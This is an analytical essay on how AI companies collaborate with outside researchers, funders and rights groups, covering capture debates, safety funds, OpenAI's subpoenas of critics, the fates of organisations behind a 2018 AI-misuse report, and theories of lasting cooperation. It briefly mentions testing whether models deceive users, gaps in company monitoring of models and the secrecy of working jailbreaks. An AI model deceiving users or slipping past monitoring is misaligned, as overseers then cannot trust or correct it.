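Critics who argue that outside partners are captured often add that companies use friendly experts to weaken regulation. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 10 interviews, the experts named influence over academics as an important channel, while agenda-setting came up in 15 and direct advocacy in 13.

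Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out competitors. The sample was small, and the interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some of the answers.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. However, companies are entitled to make this argument in public. A count of press reports cannot show whether officials acted on it, or whether the public lost anything as a result.

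Public comments on proposed AI rules suggest that companies are not overwhelming American regulators with their own research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from American agencies. Comments from universities and civil-society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did.

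Tran and colleagues also found that businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Outsiders can supply evidence to a regulator without a company's permission. But the study did not measure whether citations affected the final rules, and companies can also influence those rules through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

Organizations outside the AI companies also have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that universities, lawyers, media companies and others whom AI threatens might also try to sway a regulator. Outside partners face similar pressures, since a group that refuses company money usually depends on a foundation or a government with its own aims.

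### Credibility without change

The clearest precedent is the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette companies set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have given more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Many were good science, but most had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that jurors in a 1990 case against a cigarette maker saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the money.

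Lawsuits later exposed the tobacco companies' motives. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have similar motives, but argue that the companies' money distorts research regardless. They also accept that most people think technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have done more good than harm.

Access Now left the Partnership on AI partly because it saw no sign that membership was changing the companies. But partners do sometimes change what companies do. Anthropic corrected a risk report after METR criticised it, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after outside researchers found gaps. In both cases the outsiders had seen internal evidence and published at least part of what they found. Other projects do give companies credibility without changing them. This is most likely where the partner contributes a name and some advice, and has no way to tell the public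 that the company ignored the advice.

### Ways to fund outside work

An intermediary between AI companies and researchers can make the researchers less dependent on the companies. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund had more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes the fund's first manager, the non-profit Meridian Institute, as independent.

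Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the companies govern, then took over the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 applicants, sharing more than $5 million. They included SecureBio, four universities and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users. The Forum said the proposals had gone through "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers.

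The fund has supported useful work, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which helps show whether a model could assist someone with dangerous work on viruses (Frontier Model Forum, *Latest from the FMF*). Judging by their titles, all 11 of the later projects study AI systems or build tools, and none examines how the companies behave. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects", so this focus is unlikely to change.

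The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund called the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from public bodies, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The institute runs the competition for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon supplies computing. No company can choose a researcher on its own, but the government decides what the fund is for, so a researcher who studies bias or disinformation would need to find money elsewhere.

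The table shows what each arrangement does about dependence.

| Arrangement | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funders | Nothing directly, though readers can allow for a conflict of interest | Dependence on money, access and jobs |
| AI Safety Fund under Meridian | Companies' control over who gets a grant | Dependence on company money and access |
| AI Safety Fund under the Forum | Dependence on any single company | Dependence on the companies as a group |
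| Alignment Project | Companies' control over who gets a grant | Dependence on government priorities, company computing and access |
| Refusal of company fees, as at METR | Dependence on company money | Dependence on access and on donors |

Even a fund with independent managers can improve a company's image. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, sponsored by Amazon and the US National Science Foundation, as one way technology companies responded to bad publicity. They want universities to go beyond disclosure and discuss limits on company money. Strict limits would be practical for research that needs only public data, but security researchers working inside a laboratory would still need its permission to enter, even with independent funding.

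Some corporate philanthropy has no intermediary. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. The law does not require the foundation to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. Some non-profit leaders were uneasy about the prospect of such a large donor, partly because OpenAI had recently taken legal action to obtain documents from its critics.

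### OpenAI's demands to its critics

In 2025 at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas from the company, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, was suing over its move away from its non-profit origins.

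One recipient of OpenAI's subpoenas was Encode, a small AI safety group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and supported SB 53, a Californian bill on transparency and whistleblowers. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI #15* (thezvi), Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena at dinner time and that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about the bill.

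Another recipient was the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes its founder, Tyler Johnston, as its only employee. OpenAI asked for the group's communications with journalists and others. Johnston replied that the group had never taken Musk's money and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he also said that insurers had since refused to cover the group because of the news reports.

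The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports a different account from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors had ties to its critics. He said that delivery by a sheriff's deputy was standard and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how the bill fitted with other standards.

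OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who funded a group that had taken its opponent's side in court. Companies can also argue that funders have captured their critics. Google once questioned a campaign group's research because Oracle, Google's rival, had paid for it. But Kwon's explanation does not easily explain why OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's communications about a state bill. A narrower request about money from Musk would have settled the funding question and burdened the groups less.

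The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which California's governor signed that autumn. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether the company had treated the non-profits fairly.

Nobody has measured how the episode affected joint work, but some effects are likely. A group with one employee may have to stop its other work to answer a subpoena, while a large think tank can pay lawyers to do it. Critics may write less down, or avoid sharing drafts with people at rival companies. The Chatham House Rule offers little protection, because it is a promise between participants that does not bind a court. A rights group might also hesitate to join a company's confidential project if it could later face that company in a lawsuit.

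### Secrecy and the public

Some critics worry more about how few people make the decisions than about who advises the companies. In October, Austin (2026) argued in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials were making dangerous choices in private, without political accountability. Austin cited polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

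Austin was also suspicious of the White House accord, which allows the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. In Austin's view, this lets the government approve the cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust action against the rest. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. The polls suggest that the public wants rules, but they do not show whom it would trust to write them.

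The opposing view is that security work needs small groups of experts who can keep secrets. Suppose each person who knows about a working jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people and about 63% with 100. Experts also need less explanation, which saves time during an attack. Few campaign groups would argue that the public should see instructions for getting a model to help make a biological weapon.

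The argument for keeping technical details secret is good, but it does not justify keeping the rules secret as well. People can discuss how much risk a company may take, or which customers it should refuse, without seeing any jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum has invited public comments on how it rates jailbreaks. The hardest decisions are those that depend on secret intelligence. A few civil-society representatives with security clearance could examine the evidence, but they could not fully explain their conclusions to their organizations' members.

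Researchers who refuse to take part miss information that outsiders can't get. METR, for example, learned things about Anthropic's monitoring that no reader of the public risk report could have known. Abdalla and Abdalla, among the strongest critics of company money, concede that critical research is nearly impossible without access to the companies' systems. They want the law to require companies to give access to academics who have no company ties. Until it does, a researcher who wants to examine an unreleased model has to accept some conflict of interest.

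People without inside access can still learn a lot from leaks and public data, but neither is dependable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how documents from the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen revealed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Such leaks usually come after the harm and show only what one person managed to copy. Companies can also cut off access to data, as most social media companies did after giving researchers extensive access in the mid-2010s. Security groups therefore benefit from having some members inside the companies and others with no obligations to them.

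### A test for any project

Asking who can publish an unwelcome finding and who can leave without losing their income gives a reasonable idea of how independent a project's partners are.

METR is fairly free to criticise its work with Anthropic in public and to leave without losing income, although it would lose its access if it left. A member of the American government's AI consortium can also leave without losing income, but cannot freely criticise the work in public while it stays. Irregular could lose part of its business if it fell out with its clients. A company employee who helps write a joint report may need permission to publish, and could lose a salary by resigning in protest.

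Evidence of a partner's independence should come from contracts and accounts where these are public. A past finding that embarrassed the company is better evidence than a promise of editorial freedom. Who chose the partner also matters, because a company can give complete freedom to a researcher whose conclusions it already expects to like.

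## What makes collaboration last

Outside partners can influence a company only while they work with it or while it still acts on their joint work. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI shows how such partnerships can change over time. Its cover listed five organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security. The Future of Humanity Institute, which led the work, has since closed. The other four still existed in December 2026, but OpenAI had become a very different organisation.

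### What became of the five organisations

The Future of Humanity Institute began at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project and lasted almost 19 years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It was also well funded, including by a £13.3 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018. But it belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, which stopped it from hiring or raising funds from 2020, and much of the grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

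Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, blames its closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails about moving a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg also admits that the institute neglected university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. Oxford's short statement, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, thanked the researchers but gave no reasons, so the public explanation comes almost entirely from the institute's side.

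The institute usually hired people on two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg counts this as a strength because it let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. It also made the institute easy to close, since the faculty could wait for the contracts to end.

The Future of Humanity Institute produced the 2018 report through its Governance of AI Program, which later became the institute's largest team. In 2021 the team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

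Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has become more closely tied to its university. It is one of three research centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and it teaches a master's degree in global risk. A university probably finds it harder to close a centre with students than one that depends on research grants. *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, the institute's advertisement for a post starting by September 2026, mentions several other recent appointments. The centre also has an AI team, whose past work includes scenarios of malicious use, according to the job advertisement *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*.

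The Center for a New American Security has pursued one of the ideas in the 2018 research agenda. In its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers examined how security features in AI chips could help governments enforce rules about who may use the chips. The centre has also studied how AI affects hacking and the risk of biological weapons.

EFF's AI work has moved further from the report, and much of it concerns how police and other authorities use AI. In 2025, for example, EFF investigated Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. EFF objected that the product did not keep the AI's first draft, so a court could not tell which words the officer had added. This work is valuable, but EFF doesn't need to partner with an AI laboratory to do it.

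OpenAI was a non-profit when its staff worked on the 2018 report. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, but it owned 26% of the shares at the time of the change. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

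Those investors will eventually want a return. Revell reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive put a stock market listing on hold so the company could concentrate on safety. A research group that began working with OpenAI in 2018 because it was a fellow non-profit would now have to reconsider the partnership. The OpenAI Foundation could now also fund such groups. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

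### Where the authors went

Several people who wrote the 2018 report changed employers and kept working on the same problems. Miles Brundage, the lead author, moved from Oxford to OpenAI in 2018 and left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely. He later founded the auditing institute AVERI. He kept his network of collaborators through these moves and has helped to lead three large joint reports, each from a different employer: the 2018 report at Oxford, its 2020 successor at OpenAI, and *Frontier AI Auditing* at AVERI.

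Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were two of the three OpenAI authors on the 2018 paper. Both left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and helped to found Anthropic. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose conduct the other authors now study.

Helen Toner worked for Open Philanthropy in 2018. She later helped set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In October 2023 she co-wrote a Georgetown paper, *Decoding Intentions*, that compared OpenAI's handling of safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that such criticism from a director damaged the company. The following month, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner lost her board seat but continued to work at Georgetown. Her tie to OpenAI lasted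 five years after the report, then ended over the kind of criticism that outsiders are expected to provide.

Peter Eckersley left EFF to become the Partnership on AI's first research director, and EFF's connection with the 2018 group seems to have ended when he changed jobs. According to a photo caption in Sandberg's history, Eckersley was a research associate of the Oxford institute, and he and Sandberg started another organisation, the AI Objectives Institute, "while procrastinating on a joint paper". Eckersley died in 2022.

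Eckersley also helped to create Let's Encrypt, a project that did not depend on him. It gives websites free certificates, the digital documents that let a browser set up an encrypted connection. EFF, Mozilla and researchers at the University of Michigan developed it together, with early sponsorship from companies such as Cisco and Akamai. They gave it its own non-profit with permanent staff, and it now serves hundreds of millions of websites.

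Personal ties are a fragile basis for joint work because a successor does not inherit them. They can also weaken independence. A shared history may help an auditor get a meeting, but it may also make a harsh report more awkward to write. Brundage once co-authored a paper with the head of a company that AVERI might audit.

### Three theories of why people keep cooperating

Scholars had studied long-lived cooperation for decades before AI companies took it up. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked why some communities share pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries while others ruin them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared successes and failures and found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet:

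1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local circumstances, and those who gain more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
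7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups, each of which manages its own part.

One of Ostrom's examples is Törbel, a Swiss village that has shared its mountain pastures for more than 500 years. A rule from 1517 let each family send up only as many cows as it could feed through the winter, so nobody could bring in extra animals for the summer. Villagers counted the cows at the start of the season because each family's share of the cheese depended on the number. An official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and keep half the fine. The rule lasted because checking on neighbours took little effort and rewarded those who did it.

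Applied to AI, Ostrom's theory has to treat members' willingness to share as the resource that can run out, if some members leak reports or never send any. A report about a jailbreak, unlike grass in a shared pasture, is not used up when members read it. Ostrom's conditions predict that a small exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum's will last longer than one with hundreds of members, provided the six companies can see who contributes. They also predict trouble for a group whose host can overrule it, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute.

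Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash take the companies' point of view in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), treating a voluntary programme as a club. A company takes on obligations that the law does not impose, and in return it may use the club's good name with customers, regulators and neighbours. One company's use of the name does not diminish another's, but non-members cannot use it.

Potoski and Prakash's main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. It sets no limits on pollution, but members must keep records, train staff and let outside auditors inspect their systems. Carmakers including Ford began to require it from their suppliers, so joining brought suppliers sales. Potoski and Prakash found that American factories in the programme spent less time in breach of air-pollution law than similar factories outside it.

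The club is vulnerable because members can benefit from its name while neglecting their duties. If too many do, the name loses value and conscientious members have less reason to stay. The theory therefore predicts that a club without inspections will gradually fill with companies that want only the name. It also predicts that companies will make concessions to keep rights groups in the club, since a membership list without critics is less convincing.

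The Partnership on AI does not fit that second prediction well. Its main companies stayed after Access Now resigned in protest, and there is little sign that they offered much to keep it from leaving. Perhaps their customers had never paid attention to the member list. The companies may also value the meetings more than being publicly associated with the Partnership, in which case the theory is wrong about which benefit keeps them there.

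In work published around 2000, David Guston described "boundary organisations", which scientists and politicians both rely on. In his theory, such a body answers to people on each side, employs or consults both, and produces things that each can use for its own purposes. Politicians get advice they can defend, and scientists get a hearing without having to become politicians. The organisation stays stable as long as neither side thinks it has become a tool of the other.

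The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972, had a governing board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Its experts set out policy options without recommending one, so members of Congress who disagreed could use the same report. The *International AI Safety Report* also avoids recommendations.

Guston's theory predicts that a body will fail when one side stops finding it useful. In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to cut spending ended the Office's funding. Its careful balance had protected it from many accusations of bias, but not from politicians who thought they could do without it.

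### The end of Stanford's election research

The Stanford Internet Observatory, which wrote the 2023 paper on AI and propaganda with OpenAI and Georgetown, began to lose its leaders that November, when its founding director, Alex Stamos, left the post. Michigan Public (2024) reported the following June that Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager and a co-author of the paper. According to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, the eight-person team would do no more research on elections.

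The Stanford Internet Observatory had run partnerships that tracked online rumours about American elections and COVID-19. During the 2020 election, it and its partners reported some misleading posts to social media companies, which decided what to do about them. Republicans called this censorship, and the observatory faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) quotes "Free speech wins again!" as the reaction of Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee.

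The Stanford Internet Observatory denied in a statement that the university had dismantled it because of outside pressure. It said that its founding grants would soon run out, but that its child safety work, journal and annual conference would continue. It also said that staff would keep studying some questions about misinformation in the 2024 election, which at least partly contradicts Platformer's report.

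Jordan had an interest in taking credit, and Stanford had an interest in denying it. Both explanations could be true, because donors may be reluctant to support a laboratory that attracts lawsuits. Either way, the observatory kept its name but lost the people who had led its work with companies. Guston's theory fits this case well, because the observatory needed politicians from both parties to accept it as a research group, and one party came to see it as an agent of the other.

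### A day without a contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people discussing or repairing it know they are working on the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has run the list since 1999. Hundreds of companies and other organisations assign the numbers, and security tools around the world depend on them.

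In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE list was about to expire with no renewal in place. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the list, used an option at the last minute to extend the $57.8 million contract for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, called the list vital in *Strengthening the CVE Program* and pointed out how heavily it relied on the American government.

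The scare led others to prepare substitutes. Some members of the list's board set up a CVE Foundation to look for other ways to govern and fund it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws, and a security company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of numbers in case the original system stopped. CISA responded in September 2025 by claiming leadership of the programme and describing itself as a "neutral steward". The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* describes a debate between CISA and board members over who should control the list.

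By early 2026 the CVE programme's funding was more secure. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the programme appeared to have its own protected line in CISA's budget, where it had previously competed for leftover money. But MITRE refused to show the new contract even to the programme's board. The 24 board members mostly advise, while MITRE makes the final operational decisions. By Ostrom's standards this is a weakness, because the people who depend on the rules cannot change them or see the agreement that funds the programme.

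In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that lawmakers planned to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. The security company runZero noted that CISA had three of the board's 24 seats and no power to appoint anyone to the others. The amendment would give CISA formal authority over who joined. In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*.

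A law would make the CVE list harder to abandon by accident but would also tie it more closely to one government. Arguments about quality continue despite steady funding. The number of recorded flaws is rising fast. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, Starks (2026) found experts sceptical of the agency's plan, partly because the agency had not released the figures needed to measure improvement.

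### Five conditions and their exceptions

The table shows, for six cases, whether the body, its mix of partners and its effect on companies have lasted.

| Case | Body | Partners | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 report group | Disbanded as planned | Some authors still work together | Plausible but hard to trace |
| Partnership on AI | Survives | Most companies stayed, several rights groups did not | Visible in a few projects |
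| Global Network Initiative | Survives | EFF and a university centre left | Member companies still face assessments |
| Let's Encrypt | Survives | EFF and company sponsors still support it | Large, and visible in everyday use |
| CVE list | Survives after a scare | Stayed, but some built substitutes | Large, and visible in everyday use |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Kept its name in 2024 | Election partnerships ended | Unclear |

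These few cases were chosen because they are relevant and well documented, not because they are typical. Groups that failed quietly in their first year are missing because they left few records. The cases can show that a condition is not always necessary or not always enough, but they cannot show how much it improves a body's chances of lasting. Survival also doesn't prove that a body is effective, since it can last for decades because it costs little to run and requires nothing difficult of its members.

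A narrow shared task is the most obvious thing that might help a collaboration last, provided people outside the group also accept the task. The founders of Let's Encrypt could work together on issuing certificates without agreeing about surveillance or copyright. Everyone can see whether a certificate is valid, so the partners have little to argue about. The Stanford observatory's election partnerships also had a narrow task, identifying false rumours during elections, but one political party considered it illegitimate and the partnerships did not last. Much of AI security is suitable, such as protecting model weights from thieves, but a project on how governments use AI for surveillance would have powerful opponents from the start.

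Having several funders should also help. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. A body with one funder has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. With three funders, its chance rises to about 75% if it can manage with any two and always replaces a lost funder before the next year begins. This assumes the funders decide independently, but a political attack or a recession may lead all of them to withdraw at once.

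The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study air pollution. They agreed to share its core costs equally, so neither could dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda. Industry had disputed two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed them. An AI testing institute could copy this arrangement, though, unlike air-pollution researchers, it would also need a right of access to the systems it tests.

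The Future of Humanity Institute is the exception, because having several funders did not protect it when its host faculty at Oxford would not let it hire. Until 2016 it received about 60% of its money from Oxford's Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors, and it later received large grants from other sources. A group with many funders can still fail because of one host if that host employs its staff or controls its bank account.

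Partners may also stay because they need what a collaboration produces. The CVE list survived its funding scare largely because its sudden loss would have disrupted security teams everywhere, and CISA found money within about a day. Most of those teams had never paid for the list, so their need protected it only because a government agency was willing to pay for it. The Partnership on AI has lasted without such a product. No company is known to need its guidance on releasing models, but companies and foundations have supported it for ten years. They may value the contacts, or find the annual contribution too small to be worth cancelling.

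Fear of regulation has held some industries together. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They knew that another accident at any plant could bring harsh new rules for all of them. The institute inspects plants and reports privately to their owners. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the government's regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's private pressure worked much better after the shutdown, and its criticism helped to force out the company's leaders.

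An organization can outlive the threat that prompted it, as the Global Network Initiative has. In 2006 members of Congress berated Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco over their dealings with Chinese censors, and one introduced a bill to restrict such business. Negotiations on shared principles followed, and the initiative began in 2008. The bill never passed, but the initiative still exists, perhaps because companies had found other uses for it. If this pattern holds for AI, the threat of a law will matter most when companies decide whether to join and how much to promise, and less when they decide whether to stay.

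Collaboration may also last longer when members can disagree without leaving. Pete Allor sits on the CVE board and co-founded the CVE Foundation, which was looking for alternatives to the programme he helps to oversee. He has publicly asked how the programme measures its benefits and said that the answer "can't be secret". He was able to do this and stay on the board. When the funding improved, he preferred to reform the existing programme, asking, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" If the board had expelled its critics, it would probably have pushed them into building a rival list.

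EFF left the Global Network Initiative because secrecy kept it uninformed, and Access Now left the Partnership on AI because it saw too little change. Both were free to object, but that was not enough to keep them. Critics are likely to stay only if they know enough to object to the right things and their objections sometimes lead to changes. An AI company that wants rights groups to stay would have to give them information that could embarrass it and occasionally change its plans in response to their criticism.
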